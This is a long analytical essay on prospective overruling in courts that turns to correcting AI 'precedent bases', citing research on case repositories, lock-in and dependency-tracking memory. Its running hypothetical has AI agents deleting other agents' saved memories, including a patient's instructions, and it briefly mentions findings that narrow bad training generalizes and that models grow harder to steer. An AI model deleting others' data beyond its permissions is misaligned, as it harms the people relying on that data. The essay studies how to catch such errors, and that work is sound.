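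In *Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court extended Harlan's reasoning to civil cases. Virginia had taxed the pensions of retired federal workers but not those of retired state workers. The Court had held a similar Michigan tax unlawful in 1989, and the Virginia retirees wanted refunds for earlier years. The Court held that once it applies a rule to the parties before it, that rule governs every case still open, whenever the events took place. *Harper* falls between the first and last rows of the table. People who have not yet sued can use the new rule if they are still within the time limit for suing, but people who have already lost cannot.

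Justice Sandra Day O'Connor argued in dissent that "when the Court changes its mind, the law changes with it", so the Court must decide which law governs the past. She reported the states' estimate that they would owe more than $1.8 billion. Justices Kennedy and White also wanted to keep the *Chevron Oil* test but thought the retirees should win even under it, because the 1989 decision had neither overruled a clear precedent nor settled a new question.

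*Harper* binds only courts applying federal law. Beswick's *Retroactive Adjudication* reports that state courts still limit their new rules to the future more readily than federal courts do.

### Cases that are already over

Frank Teague's prosecutor used all ten of his challenges to keep Black people off the jury. Teague's conviction had become final two and a half years before the Court ruled for Batson, so he could not use that ruling. In *Teague v. Lane* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court adopted the other half of Harlan's position, that new rules of criminal procedure generally do not reach final convictions. The lead opinion reasoned that criminal law loses much of its deterrent force if convictions never become final, and that states should not have to keep defending trials that had followed the law of their day. It still let a prisoner rely on a new rule if the rule meant the state had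 no power to punish what he did, or if the old procedure had seriously reduced the chance of an accurate verdict.

*Teague* also made it harder for prisoners to get the law changed. Under the lead opinion, a court hearing such a late challenge should not announce a new rule unless the rule would apply to every prisoner in the same position. This removes some of the most determined challengers of bad precedents, because prisoners have time and a powerful motive to attack them.

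In the 32 years after *Teague*, no new rule qualified for the second exception. In 2020 the Court held that juries must be unanimous to convict anyone of a serious crime, rejecting a 1972 decision. Thedrick Edwards was serving life in Louisiana after a jury convicted him over the objections of one or two of its members, depending on the charge. In *Edwards v. Vannoy* (2021), the Court held by six votes to three that its 2020 ruling did not help people whose convictions were final, and it abolished the second exception. Justice Kagan found this hard to reconcile with the Court's description of unanimity a year earlier as fundamental to a fair trial.

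*Edwards* covered only federal review, so states could still apply the unanimity rule to old convictions in their own courts. Louisiana and Oregon were the last two states to let divided juries convict. In 2022 Oregon's supreme court applied the rule retroactively and Louisiana's refused, so a prisoner's chance of a new trial depended on which state had convicted him.

Finality is a stronger argument for keeping some old verdicts than others. Retrying a burglary after ten years may be impossible, and if the only complaint is about how the police found the evidence, the first verdict was probably right. But if the old procedure made mistakes more likely, letting its verdicts stand keeps more innocent people in prison. With the second exception abolished, federal courts no longer distinguish between these cases.

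### Reliance and the remedy

Beswick argues that new rulings should always apply to the past, partly because they rarely come as a complete surprise. A dispute takes years to reach the highest court, and by then anyone who follows the law can see that the old rule is in doubt. This was true of the two precedents that the Supreme Court overruled in June 2026, because earlier decisions had been undermining both. The argument does not fit Huson's case, because his time limit had passed before anyone told him it existed.

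Advance warning of an overruling may also do little to help those who rely on the old rule. For decades a 1977 decision let public-sector unions charge fees to nonmembers. The Supreme Court overruled it in *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), and workers sued for refunds that some scholars warned could bankrupt unions. A union that saw the decision coming could have stopped collecting the fees, but it would have lost income that the law still allowed.

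Beswick proposes applying the new rule to the past but limiting what people can claim. Courts have an old power, called laches, to refuse relief to someone who waited too long and harmed the other side by waiting. A court might let workers recover a year or two of fees instead of everything the ordinary time limit would allow. That is more flexible than refusing all past claims. But it is a little hard to blame a worker for waiting when she would have lost under Supreme Court precedent.

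The federal appeals courts went further than Beswick suggested and held that unions could keep fees they had collected in good faith, including those of Mark Janus, who had won the case. *Janus* was retroactive in theory, but the workers got no money for the past, so people may receive less than they would expect when a court announces that its rulings always apply retroactively.

### Europe, Britain and India

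The European Court of Justice dealt with past claims more openly in *Defrenne v Sabena* (1976). Gabrielle Defrenne, a flight attendant for the Belgian airline Sabena, earned less than men doing the same job. The treaty that founded the European Economic Community had promised equal pay, but many governments and employers assumed workers could not enforce that promise directly in court. The Court held that they could. The British and Irish governments had warned that back pay would be very expensive. The Court also accepted that employers had reason to misunderstand the law, because the European Commission had failed to take governments to court over equal pay.

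The Court therefore ruled that nobody could claim equal pay under the treaty for periods before the judgment, except workers who had already sued or made an equivalent claim. Defrenne had sued in 1968, so the exception covered her. The judgment upset what people had believed the law to be, so the Court faced the same problem as if it had overruled a precedent. The equal pay duty had bound Belgium since 1962, so a woman underpaid since then could lose up to 14 years of back pay, though national time limits might have barred some of it anyway.

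British judges have left open the possibility of prospective overruling in rare cases, but they have not used it. In *Spectrum Plus* (2005), the House of Lords had to decide who gets paid first when a company fails. In 1979 a High Court judge had held that a standard bank form gave the bank first claim on money owed by the company's customers, ahead of the company's employees and the tax authorities. Banks used the form for the next 25 years. The Law Lords decided that the judge had been wrong, and the bank asked them to change the rule only for the future.

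Several of the Law Lords thought they could do this in a wholly exceptional case, but none thought this was one. A single High Court judge had made the 1979 decision, and banks knew that a higher court might disagree, so the bank's reliance on it was real but not very secure. Protecting that reliance would have been at the expense of creditors who, on the correct view of the law, should have been paid first.

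India's Supreme Court has used the technique on a much larger scale. In *Golak Nath v State of Punjab* (1967), a family challenged a land reform law that let each of them keep only 30 acres. Amendments to the constitution protected such laws from challenge. The Court held by six votes to five that Parliament could not amend the constitution to take away fundamental rights, and overruled two of its earlier decisions. Land reform across India depended on the existing amendments, and undoing it would have caused chaos, so five of the six judges in the majority said the new rule would apply only to future amendments. The family therefore lost the land even though the Court had accepted its argument. The Court overruled *Golak Nath* itself six years later.

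In 2024 the Court devised a more elaborate arrangement for taxes on mining. A 1989 decision by seven judges had treated the royalties companies pay for minerals as a tax, which restricted what the states could collect. In 2004 five judges concluded that a key sentence of that decision contained a typing error. Nine judges settled the matter in July 2024, ruling for the states by eight to one. The mining companies, which faced enormous bills, asked the Court to apply the ruling only to the future.

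The Court refused in August 2024 but softened the effect. States may collect the tax only on transactions from April 1, 2005. Companies can pay in instalments over twelve years, starting in April 2026, and owe no interest or penalties for the period before the July judgment. If a company pays in twelve equal yearly instalments without interest, and could earn 8% a year on the money, the instalments are worth only about 68% of the bill on the day the first one is due.

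This order separates how far back a new rule reaches from how quickly people must pay for the past, two questions that the American cases tended to treat as one. A court worried about bankruptcies can give people time to pay without cancelling what they owe. This works only for money, since nobody can return the years a prisoner has served.

### Making it cheaper to admit a mistake

The best argument for prospective overruling is that it lets courts correct mistakes they would otherwise keep. In an early example from 1848, an Ohio court decided that the state legislature had no power to grant divorces, although it had been granting them. The court let the existing divorces stand. If the ruling had applied to them, people who had since remarried would have found that they were still married to their former spouses.

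Prospective overruling reduces T, the cost of changing the rule, in the formula for when overruling is worthwhile. If a wrong rule would cost 500 and protecting past transactions cuts T from 400 to 100, the threshold for overruling falls from 90% to 60%. The formula leaves out any benefit to past victims, so it makes prospective overruling look somewhat better than it is.

McGinnis and Rappaport (2024), in *An Originalist Approach to Prospective Overruling*, want the US Supreme Court to use prospective overruling for precedents that conflict with the original meaning of the Constitution. The Court would declare that a statute violates the Constitution but keep enforcing it if striking it down would do enormous harm. If paper money is unconstitutional, for example, the Court could say so without making anyone's savings worthless. India's Supreme Court did much the same with land reforms in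 *Golak Nath*.

It is less certain that courts need this help. The Supreme Court of the 1960s probably went further because it could leave old convictions in place, and some of its members said so. But the Court has kept overruling precedents since it largely gave up prospective rulings. It can still leave final cases alone or limit the remedy, which may be enough for most purposes.

Making change easier also makes bad changes easier. Justice Hugo Black, whom the US Supreme Court quoted in *Linkletter*, thought judges were less tempted to make law when their decisions had to apply to the past. In his view, the upheaval that a retroactive ruling causes is a useful restraint. This argument is strongest for a court whose rulings swing back and forth as its members change. It is weaker when the court has discovered a factual mistake, because the upheaval then delays a correction that nearly everyone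 wants.

White doubted that retroactivity makes much difference to whether judges look like legislators, because people who think the Court had no business making a new rule will not object any less if it also applies the rule to old cases. He was probably right about public opinion, but Harlan's point was that a judge who must decide every open case by the new rule cannot choose which litigants benefit from it.

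### Why anyone would bring the case

A court can correct a precedent only if somebody challenges it, and prospective overruling can take away the reason to do so. In *Stovall v. Denno* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to apply new rules about identifying suspects to most earlier defendants. It let the two who had won the new rules benefit from them, partly so that lawyers would still have a reason to argue for changes in the law.

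An invented example shows how much the choice matters. An airline underpaid 1,000 flight attendants by $40,000 each, and all have since left the airline. Under a precedent, they have no claim, but there is a 25% chance the court will overrule it. Suing costs an attendant $6,000 in legal fees, win or lose. For the option where the court applies the new rule only to the parties before it, assume that 50 attendants have sued and the court is equally likely to pick any of their cases.

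| New rule applies to | Expected gain from suing | Sue? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 25% × $40,000 − $6,000 = $4,000 | Yes |
| Future events only | −$6,000 | No |
| Future events and the present parties | 25% × 1/50 × $40,000 − $6,000 = −$5,800 | No |
| Future events and all open cases | 25% × $40,000 − $6,000 = $4,000 | Yes |

Letting only the claims already in court benefit from the new rule retroactively, as *Defrenne* did, fully restores the incentive to sue. It may even work better than applying the rule retroactively to everyone, because an attendant who waits for someone else to win gets nothing. If the rule covered everyone, each attendant would prefer to let somebody else pay for the test case and then claim her own $40,000 cheaply, and if they all waited, nobody would sue.

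It is also much cheaper for the airline, which would pay $2 million to the 50 attendants who sued instead of $40 million to all 1,000. The drawback is that the other 950 get nothing. They may have been too poor to sue, or may have trusted a lawyer who correctly told them that the precedent was against them.

The saving disappears if joining in becomes easy. If an attendant could protect her position by filing a $100 form, all 1,000 should do it as soon as they hear about the test case, and the airline would again face a bill of $40 million. A court could prevent this by choosing an earlier cut-off, such as the day the test case began. But then someone who sued a day later, for the same reasons and at the same expense, would be denied the benefit of the ruling, as Griffith would have been without Harlan's argument.

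Prospective rulings discourage some litigants more than others. The railway in *Sunburst* lost its case but escaped refunds on later shipments, which may have been worth more. A company or association that expects many similar disputes can benefit from a ruling that covers only the future, but a former flight attendant cannot. Rubin expected judge-made law to come to favour whichever side keeps returning to court, and regular prospective overruling would strengthen that tendency.

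### Dropping a method but keeping its results

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court limited the disruption in a different way. Herring fishing companies objected to a federal rule that made them pay for observers on their boats. The lower courts had deferred to the agency's reading of the law, as the 1984 *Chevron* decision required. The Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to work out the best reading themselves.

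Courts had used *Chevron* to decide thousands of cases over 40 years. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Court was not calling those results into question. An earlier holding that a particular regulation was lawful remained a precedent, and the court's reliance on *Chevron* was not a good enough reason to overrule it. That protection covered even the result in *Chevron* itself, which let a factory count all its smokestacks as a single source of pollution under the Clean Air Act.

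In *Loper Bright*, the Court dropped the *Chevron* method for new questions but kept the answers it had already produced, for the future as well as the past. A factory that installs new equipment next year can still rely on the 1984 reading of the Clean Air Act. This differs from prospective overruling, which keeps the old rule for past events but applies the new one to everything that happens later.

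Keeping the results of past cases makes sense if the poor method used to decide them often gave good results. Suppose courts upheld 1,000 regulations by deferring to agencies, and careful judges would have upheld 800 of them without deferring. Reconsidering all 1,000 would find 200 mistakes, or one for every five regulations reviewed. That is worthwhile only if the harm from each mistake outweighs the effort of five reviews. Waiting for people to complain about the worst results would take less work, provided that the people harmed are able to complain and a court will listen.

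Kagan, dissenting, doubted that the old results would be safe, because a judge who wants to overrule one can usually find some further reason and call it a special justification. Many regulations had no court decision to protect them, because nobody had thought it worth suing while *Chevron* was in force. Three days after overruling *Chevron*, the Court made old regulations easier to challenge. It held in *Corner Post* that the six-year time limit for a business to sue starts on the day the regulation first harms it.

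The same technique could let a lot of harm continue. In the storage example, adjudicators might stop reasoning that a saved memory is "only a file" but keep the ruling that lets agents clear out whole folders. The next agent to run short of space would still be allowed to delete a patient's instructions.

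## How an early ruling spreads through an AI precedent base

How far the ruling on folders would reach depends on how AI systems use the precedent base. Researchers have proposed that a system look up past rulings whenever a new request arrives, or that developers train a model on the rulings beforehand.

### Proposals for using past rulings

In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe how to build such a base. They start with a few "seed" cases, questions that someone might put to an AI system. For legal advice they collected 33, many from a Reddit forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data asks what legal strategy to follow. Twenty legal experts, in groups of three or four, then discussed what would change their view of a good answer, such as whether some of the players are children. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, writes variations of each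 case by changing these factors. Finally, members of the public rate how appropriate and harmful five kinds of answer, from a refusal to specific advice, would be.

Feng and colleagues want the repository to keep growing, with a new case added whenever a request has no close precedent, but they describe no step for withdrawing a judgment. The experts' early choices could also have lasting effects. If nobody in a workshop on storage discussed what a saved memory contains, GPT-4 would not vary the contents, and the public would judge no such cases unless a volunteer added one. Caputo similarly objects that the method varies only what a few experts already consider important. He would have the public choose principles and then judge cases that a model writes to test them.

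*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) uses past decisions to settle new cases. In its main tests, a program finds the 15 past cases whose text is closest in meaning to the new one. A person or a language model then marks which of these are precedents, and the decisions in those precedents determine the result.

They tried this on two tasks: deciding which comments to remove from three Reddit communities, and predicting how toxic two groups of people would find social media posts. A language model using precedents matched the group's own decisions more often than one using written guidelines, by 21 to 33 percentage points in four of the five groups. Human decision-makers also improved in those four groups, but only when they had to follow the precedents. When they could read the old cases and then decide freely, they did no better than with guidelines. In the fifth group, they clearly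 improved only when they could decide freely.

These results show that binding precedents usually reproduce a group's past decisions well, but not that those decisions were right, because the test counts a match with the group's own record as correct. If moderators had been removing harmless comments for years, the method would score well by removing more of them. Chen and Zhang assume stare decisis and treat past judgments as "a reliable source of truth". None of their three steps involves re-examining a stored decision, although they point out that a community's norms often change.

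Their setup also makes copied mistakes hard to notice. The language model receives each past case and its result, but no reasons, and it considers the cases one at a time, so it cannot detect that 14 of the 15 rest on a single early ruling. Talley doubted that cascades are common in courts because judges publish their reasons, a protection this setup lacks.

Caputo pays more attention to how rulings change. He points out that when Congress passes a law to overturn a court decision, it tells the courts that they extended earlier cases in the wrong direction. He thinks AI systems that reason from cases need similar "meta-level oversight", based on public deliberation about how the systems draw analogies. That could improve how models extend rulings, but correcting a bad ruling also requires someone to decide whether it should stand.

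Caputo also discusses *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court replaced its old test for when the government may punish dangerous speech. In his view, the need to replace the test shows which features of such cases matter. That is a good reason to keep a record of overruled decisions. But a system that learns from old and new rulings together needs a way to tell which are still in force.

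### What one ruling forces

The reason model of precedent, which the philosopher John Horty helped develop, lets us work out exactly how far a ruling reaches. *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (Canavotto, 2022) defines a case as the considerations present, each favoring one side, together with an outcome and a reason for it. The reason is one or more of the considerations that favor the winner. By deciding the case, the adjudicator ranks that reason above all the opposing considerations present, separately and together. Adding more considerations on the winner's side cannot weaken the reason. A later ruling is permitted only if its ranking does not contradict the existing rankings.

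*Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* describes the result as a shared ranking of reasons that courts build one case at a time. On this view, courts that follow precedent are fitting their decisions into that ranking, even if they describe their work as applying and modifying rules.

In the storage example, the agent's need for space favors deletion, and another agent's ownership of the memory counts against it. The adjudicator allows the deletion because the agent needs space, so the need for space now outranks another agent's ownership.

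Suppose a second agent needs space and wants to delete another agent's memory, which nobody has opened for a year. The earlier ruling ranked need above ownership even without disuse. If disuse also favors deletion, the adjudicator has to allow it, because refusing would mean ranking ownership above need and disuse combined.

She can rule either way if the agent has plenty of space and only wants to tidy up, because the earlier ruling depended on the need for space. She can also rule either way if the memory holds instructions that people rely on. She can forbid the deletion on the grounds that the instructions outrank the need for space, which doesn't contradict the earlier ruling. If she allows the deletion, the need for space outranks the instructions too.

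Suppose there are four objections to a deletion: the memory belongs to another agent, it holds instructions, its owner has objected, and there is no backup. Each can be present or absent, which makes 16 combinations. The table shows how many of these the rulings settle when the only reason for deleting is a need for space.

| Rulings so far | Must allow | Must refuse | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
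| The original ruling | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| The original, then one allowing deletion of another agent's memory that holds instructions | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| The original, then one refusing that deletion because of the instructions | 2 | 8 | 6 |

If adjudicators keep allowing deletions, each time over one more objection, two more rulings after the one in the middle row settle all 16 combinations in favor of deletion. The original ruling didn't require this, since each later adjudicator could have refused to extend the permission, but every extension left the next adjudicator with less choice. A habit of following the nearest precedent can therefore spread a mistake much further than consistency requires.

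The first adjudicator could instead have refused because the memory belonged to another agent, which would have ranked ownership above the need for space. A base with a single ruling cannot contradict itself, so this base would have been as consistent as the other, and adjudicators could have built on it for years. A difference in one early decision could therefore give two systems opposite rules on storage. Both could be free of contradictions, so checking for consistency would not reveal which had started with a mistake.

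Contradictions in the precedent base would not force anyone to reopen the question either. Canavotto proves that every new case has at least one permitted decision, whatever the base contains. This keeps the system running, but it also means adjudicators can always decide new cases without re-examining earlier rulings.

### Missing facts and conflicting rulings

Under the reason model, correcting the record of a mistaken ruling can, oddly, make the ruling more binding. If the first memory held a patient's instructions but the record doesn't mention them, later adjudicators can distinguish the ruling. If somebody adds the instructions to the record, the ruling then ranks the need for space above them as well.

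Presumably, an adjudicator cannot rank a consideration she never noticed. To reflect this, the precedent base would have to record what she knew about the case as well as what was true of it.

Real courts can also escape a precedent by reinterpreting the ruling so that it depends on facts the original court never gave as part of its reasons, as Mullins (2026) discusses in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*. If the first memory was a year old, a later adjudicator could read the ruling as covering only old memories. Mullins considers this a constrained form of overruling. The stated reason would have covered new memories too, so the adjudicator is changing the ruling.

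In a large base, some rulings are likely to conflict. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which two conflicting precedents require opposite results in a third case. It uses a simpler approach, in which a precedent binds every case that is at least as strong for the winning side. Canavotto avoids this conflict by developing Horty's suggestion that a new ruling must not add contradictions to those already in the base.

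Adjudicators can therefore still follow a mistaken ruling after one of them has tried to overrule it, if the ruling stays in the base. Suppose an adjudicator decides an identical case the other way. The two rankings now conflict, and the next adjudicator with such a case may decide it either way, because neither result adds a new contradiction.

A computer could check each new ruling for contradictions. With 20 possible considerations on each side, there are about a trillion pairs of opposing reasons to compare. Canavotto finds a shortcut in which the number of comparisons depends on the number of rulings instead, so a base of 1,000 rulings, split evenly between the two sides, would need at most 1,500. The check would catch adjudicators who disagree with earlier ones but miss an error that everyone had followed consistently.

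### Rulings stored as text

Feng and colleagues keep their repository outside the model, so different models can use it, and whoever runs it can delete a ruling. But deleting the original storage ruling might change nothing. The adjudicator who let an agent clear out a whole folder also ranked the need for space above both ownership and any extra objection to deleting many memories at once. Her ruling therefore contains the original ranking, and adjudicators still have to allow every deletion they had to allow before.

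Looking up similar cases has the same effect. Suppose the base holds 40 dependent rulings about saved memories, and a system like Chen and Zhang's retrieves the 15 rulings most similar to each new request. Someone removes the original ruling and adds five corrected ones. Even if the system retrieves all five, it also retrieves ten of the dependent rulings. If it accepts all 15 as precedents and follows the majority, it still allows deleting the memories, by ten to five. The result changes only when at least eight of the 15 are corrected rulings.

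Deleting all 40 rulings would be too crude, because some may have reached the right result despite citing a bad precedent. For example, the memory may have been empty, or its owner may have agreed to its deletion.

### Rulings trained into a model

Caputo also describes training a model on the whole repository, so that it can learn the patterns in people's judgments and apply them to new situations, including requests that resemble no single stored case. Feng's team had not yet done this when Caputo wrote the essay in 2024.

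The drawback is that nobody can remove one ruling cleanly. A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output. Training on one ruling slightly changes many weights, and training on other rulings changes the same ones, so the ruling on saved memories has no separate entry to delete. Developers could train a new model without that ruling, which is expensive, or train the existing model further on corrected rulings. Either way, they would also have to deal with the rulings in the training data that relied on it. After further training, they would need to test the model on many kinds of request, because the old ruling may have affected answers in cases that nobody connected with storage.

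Caputo cites a 2025 paper that found that training a model to behave badly in one narrow area can make it behave badly more generally. A ruling that wrongly permits something involving saved memories might likewise affect how a model treats other people's property. The effect would probably be much smaller, because one ruling among thousands influences a model less than training that concentrates on bad behavior.

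A model may also become harder to correct over time. *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) predicts that reversing a model's preferences takes more and more retraining once they have consolidated, and that models become harder to steer as they grow more competent. If so, a trained-in ruling could become entrenched even if nobody relied on it, because T, the effort needed to change it, would rise for technical reasons. These are predictions with proposed tests, not findings, so they give us reason to measure the effort of reversing a ruling but don't show that it is high.

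Developers may be able to correct a ruling that a model learned in training by giving it new text. In Posner and Saran's car accident experiment, GPT-5 applied a damages cap that was no longer law, because the materials it received still contained it. If GPT-5 had learned in training that the cap was gone, it followed the supplied text instead. That tendency would help anyone who can supply corrected text, but it would also make a model follow an outdated ruling that someone had forgotten to delete, even if it had learned better in training.

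### Recognizing an overruled precedent

A correction in text works only if the model recognizes it. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested this with 236 Supreme Court decisions that explicitly overruled earlier ones. They gave five models the full text of each decision and asked which case or cases it had overruled. An answer counted as correct only if it named every overruled case. In a separate question, they asked whether the decision had overruled a particular case, and the correct answer was always yes.

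| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed that a named case was overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% |
| Qwen3 | 2% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% |

The best model failed to give a complete answer for 63 of the 236 decisions. Some wrong answers left out one of several overruled cases, and others named a case that the opinion only mentioned or that did not appear in it. On the yes-or-no question, Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly failed by answering "unknown", which it did 131 times. GPT-5 rarely answered "unknown", and 55 times it wrongly answered that the case had not been overruled. A wrong answer of this kind is worse for an AI precedent base than an "unknown", which the system can refer to a person to check.

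The models did worse on older decisions. GPT-5 named every overruled case in 82% of the decisions since 1954 but in only 35% of those before 1882, a group of only 17 decisions. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the models know modern legal language better. The difference matters less for a new AI precedent base, whose rulings will all be recent.

These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do much better. The opinions are also long, with a median of about 17,600 words, and the longest was probably too long for GPT-5 to read at once. A precedent base could avoid the problem by labeling each overruled entry. But the test was easy in one respect, because every decision in it expressly overruled something. It included no precedents that the Court had quietly abandoned, like *Lemon*, and it did not require the models to find the dependent rulings that an overruling puts in doubt.

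### When a model's decisions become evidence

An early ruling can also spread through the decisions a model makes by following it. An AI precedent base stores human rulings, so these decisions don't enter it directly. But developers may train the next model on records of what the last one did. If agents have relied on the storage ruling 500 times, those records contain 500 examples of permitted deletions, although only one person ever considered the question. The model's decisions may also influence the people who make later rulings, if those people get used to what agents do or ask a model for advice.

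*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) presents a mathematical model of this kind of loop. A group of people estimate an unknown quantity, and each keeps collecting her own evidence. An AI system pools their beliefs and reports the result. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it already includes her own belief, so she counts her evidence twice. The AI system then pools the new, overconfident beliefs, and the cycle repeats.

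Whether the group reaches the right answer depends on the product of three numbers: how many people there are, how much the AI system trusts them, and how much they trust it. A trust of 1 means taking someone's stated confidence at face value, and 0.1 means giving it a tenth of that weight. If the product is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the right answer. If it is more than 1, the group becomes confident in a wrong answer and never recovers, however much more evidence people collect. With 100 people, trust above 0.1 in both directions is enough to cause this.

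A scaled-down version of the model shows why later evidence doesn't help. Suppose one new piece of evidence arrives in each of ten rounds, and people combine all the evidence so far with the belief that comes back from the previous round. If the loop halves the weight of that returning belief, the first piece of evidence gets 11% of the total weight, close to an equal share. If the loop doubles it, the first piece gets 50%, and the first three get 88% in total. More rounds hardly change these shares, because the loop keeps amplifying the early evidence as fast as new evidence comes in.

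This is worse than an ordinary information cascade, which a court with much better information could break. A court that mistakes copied rulings for independent opinions grows more confident without limit, as happens in Qiu and colleagues' model.

The model leaves out several things that could prevent this, including people checking facts and AI systems having sources of knowledge other than their users. Qiu and colleagues leave open how strong these forces are compared with the loop. They also note that people give each individual's opinion less weight as a group gets larger, so the threshold is harder to cross in a big population than the formula suggests.

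They then ran a simulation in which a small language model played 100 people discussing a question such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In every round, each simulated person consulted an authority, which was the same model summarizing the group's beliefs. On all four topics, opinions converged near one extreme. But the simulated people had instructions to consult the authority, and they received no new evidence from outside, which is the main thing that might have corrected them.

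Qiu and colleagues examined about 838,000 real conversations that some 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. The variety of ideas in users' messages about morality, politics and religion fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend in variety turned downward at all three of the site's switches to a newer model version that they could test. When they followed the most active users individually, all six of their measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

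Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops happened. People may have started using the newer versions for different tasks. Less variety also doesn't mean people's beliefs became less accurate. The study is a reason to take the loop seriously, but it does not show that a false belief has become locked in.

The loop could be stronger for rulings than for opinions, because a ruling changes what agents do. Because the first ruling allowed agents to delete saved memories, an adjudicator who reviews the storage question after five years might find thousands of deletions and hardly any complaints. The adjudicator might conclude that deletion is harmless, when the lack of complaints may only mean that patients never found out.

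## Ways to correct an AI precedent base

An adjudicator who sees thousands of deletions and hardly any complaints has no obvious reason to reopen the ruling on saved memories. If she does reopen it, she has to find every ruling that depends on it. Good records from earlier adjudicators would help her decide whether to reopen the ruling and find the others that depend on it.

### Recording what each ruling rests on

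Besides the facts and the result, an entry in the precedent base could hold the reason for the ruling, the factual assumptions behind it, and links to the earlier rulings it relies on. For example, the first storage ruling was based on the assumption that nobody relies on what saved memories contain. If that assumption turns out to be false, a program can follow the links and flag every ruling that depends on it.

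In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described an algorithm for this, called a truth maintenance system. The program stores each conclusion with one or more justifications, which list what must be true for the conclusion to stand. A conclusion is "in" if at least one of its justifications holds and "out" if none does. When an assumption fails, the program marks everything that depended on it as out, then restores any conclusion that has another justification made up only of things still in.

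| Ruling | Justification | After the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An agent may delete another agent's saved memory | Nobody relies on saved memories | Out |
| 2. It may overwrite one | Ruling 1 | Out |
| 3. It may clear out a particular folder | Ruling 1, or the folder's owner agreed | Out, then restored |
| 4. It may clear out such folders every night | Ruling 3 | Out, then restored |

The program first marks everything as "out" because rulings can support each other. If adjudicators later cite ruling 2 in support of ruling 1, each seems to justify the other, although nothing else supports either.

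The program restores ruling 4 because ruling 3 has been restored, but ruling 3 now stands only because one owner agreed. That owner's agreement doesn't justify clearing other people's folders every night, so a link should point to the earlier ruling's reason as well as its result.

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on the memories of AI agents. In its simulated chats, an agent publishes items such as software packages and remembers which ones have passed a check. A package may have passed only because a certain signing key was valid. Many conversations later, a user mentions that the key has been revoked but doesn't mention the package. An agent with an ordinary memory, which stores facts separately, published 62% of the items that had become unsafe in this way.

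The Tether system records what each verdict depends on and withdraws the verdict if any of those things fails. This cut unsafe publications to 0.3%, with 37% fewer checks than an agent that checked everything. Withdrawing every verdict after any failure was just as safe but took 32% more checks than Tether.

Tether worked well only when its links were complete. When users stated a dependency and the verdict in different conversations, the rate of unsafe publication rose to 9% or 22%, depending on which they stated first. In those tests, the agent published 1 of 370 unsafe items when Tether had recorded the whole chain, but 40 of 81 when a link was missing. Human adjudicators would leave out links too, as most of the Chinese judges in the war crimes experiment apparently did.

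People also make assumptions without noticing. The first adjudicator might have recorded only that a memory is a file, which is still true. Asking each adjudicator what discovery would change her mind would help, but she can't list possibilities that haven't occurred to her. Good records are therefore more useful for tracing the effects of a known mistake than for revealing a new one.

A flag should mean that a ruling needs review, not that it is wrong. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told ten language models to choose the candidate who had priority, or the highest scorer if nobody did. They then withdrew the priority. The models were right 93.1% of the time when their answer should have changed, but only 46.7% of the time when it should have stayed the same because the candidate who lost priority also had the highest score. Reasoning briefly before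 answering raised the 46.7% to 74.5%.

These models were fairly small, and the strongest ones may do better. Still, the result is a reason to have a person decide which dependent rulings survive, with help from a program like Doyle's.

A flagged ruling also needs a label showing how the system should treat it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use four in *PACMI*: active, needs verification, historical only, and superseded. Their system keeps the original text, so it can still answer questions about the past. They tested it on 100 constructed cases and supplied the links themselves. When they stopped labels from spreading to dependent records, wrong answers rose from 3 to 11 out of 300, a difference that could be due to chance.

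### Waiting for independent agreement

A mistaken first ruling does less damage if it carries little weight on its own. France, Germany and the US state of Louisiana follow *jurisprudence constante* (settled case law), in which a single decision doesn't bind later courts but a consistent line of decisions carries great weight. Caputo suggests in a footnote that the doctrine might be worth exploring for AI, but does not pursue it.

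An AI precedent base could treat a question as open until several adjudicators agree. Suppose each adjudicator decides without seeing the others' answers and is right two times in three. If a question is settled once one answer leads by three rulings, the settled answer will be right 89% of the time, compared with about 71% for the courts in the cascade. Settling a question will take seven rulings on average.

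The improvement depends on adjudicators ruling independently. Seven adjudicators who have read one another's rulings may add no more information than two, so the system should count only rulings by people who had not seen the earlier ones.

Even then, the doctrine only postpones lock-in. In Fon and Parisi's model in *Judicial Precedents in Civil Law Systems*, past decisions count as a source of law only once the share favoring one side passes a threshold. After that, a consistent line of decisions makes similar decisions more likely, so path dependence returns.

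Judges may also fail to follow the doctrine. *The Sources of Law and the Value of Precedent* (Algero, 2005) surveyed 150 Louisiana judges. More than 80% thought they had no power to overrule a decision of the state's supreme court, even one that misread the law. One appeals judge admitted that judges sometimes take "the easy way out" and treat a single appeals decision as if it had the force of law. Software could prevent this by hiding rulings until enough of them agree.

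This approach takes seven decisions where one would have been enough, and similar requests get different answers in the meantime. Rare questions might never be settled. While a question is open, agents should choose actions they can undo, such as moving a memory to cheap storage instead of deleting it.

### Review dates and triggers

A settled ruling can become wrong when conditions change. One safeguard is an expiry date, after which a ruling stops guiding agents unless an adjudicator renews it.

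Engineers who schedule inspections face a similar problem, and their approach suggests how often to review a ruling. Let c be the cost of a review, r the yearly chance that a sound ruling becomes wrong, and h the yearly harm from a wrong one. Reviewing every n years costs c/n a year. A ruling that goes wrong does so halfway between reviews on average, so the expected harm is roughly r × h × n/2 a year. The total is lowest when

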